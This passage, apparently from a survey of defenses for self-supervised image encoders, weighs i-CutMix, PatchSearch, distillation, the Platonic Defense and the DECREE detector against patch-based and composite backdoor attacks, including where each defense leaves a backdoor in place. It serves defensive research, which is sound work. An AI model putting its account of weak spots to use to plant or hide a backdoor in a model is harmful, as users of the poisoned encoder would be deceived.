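Defenders who have the training set can use methods that take less compute. They can start with i-CutMix, which adds almost no computation, and also use PatchSearch if they can train a second time. PatchSearch also identifies the poisoned images, so defenders can trace where they came from. On a clean dataset, it discards about 5 per cent of the images and does little harm.

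Composite attacks are harder to stop during training. PatchSearch leaves most of the backdoor in place, and restricting the crops lowers accuracy. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix only against patches on target-class pictures. It might also weaken composite attacks by training the encoder to handle pictures made of unrelated parts. Testing this would take little compute.

A defender who has only the encoder must either do extra computation for each prediction or accept a less accurate encoder. The Platonic Defense runs at least two extra encoders on every image, and its repair step runs another network dozens of times. Distillation is done only once but needs thousands of clean images. If a detector such as DECREE finds a backdoor, the simplest response is to use a different encoder. A negative result is weak evidence that the encoder is clean if the attacker may have used poisoned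 data and the encoder was trained on full-sized photographs.
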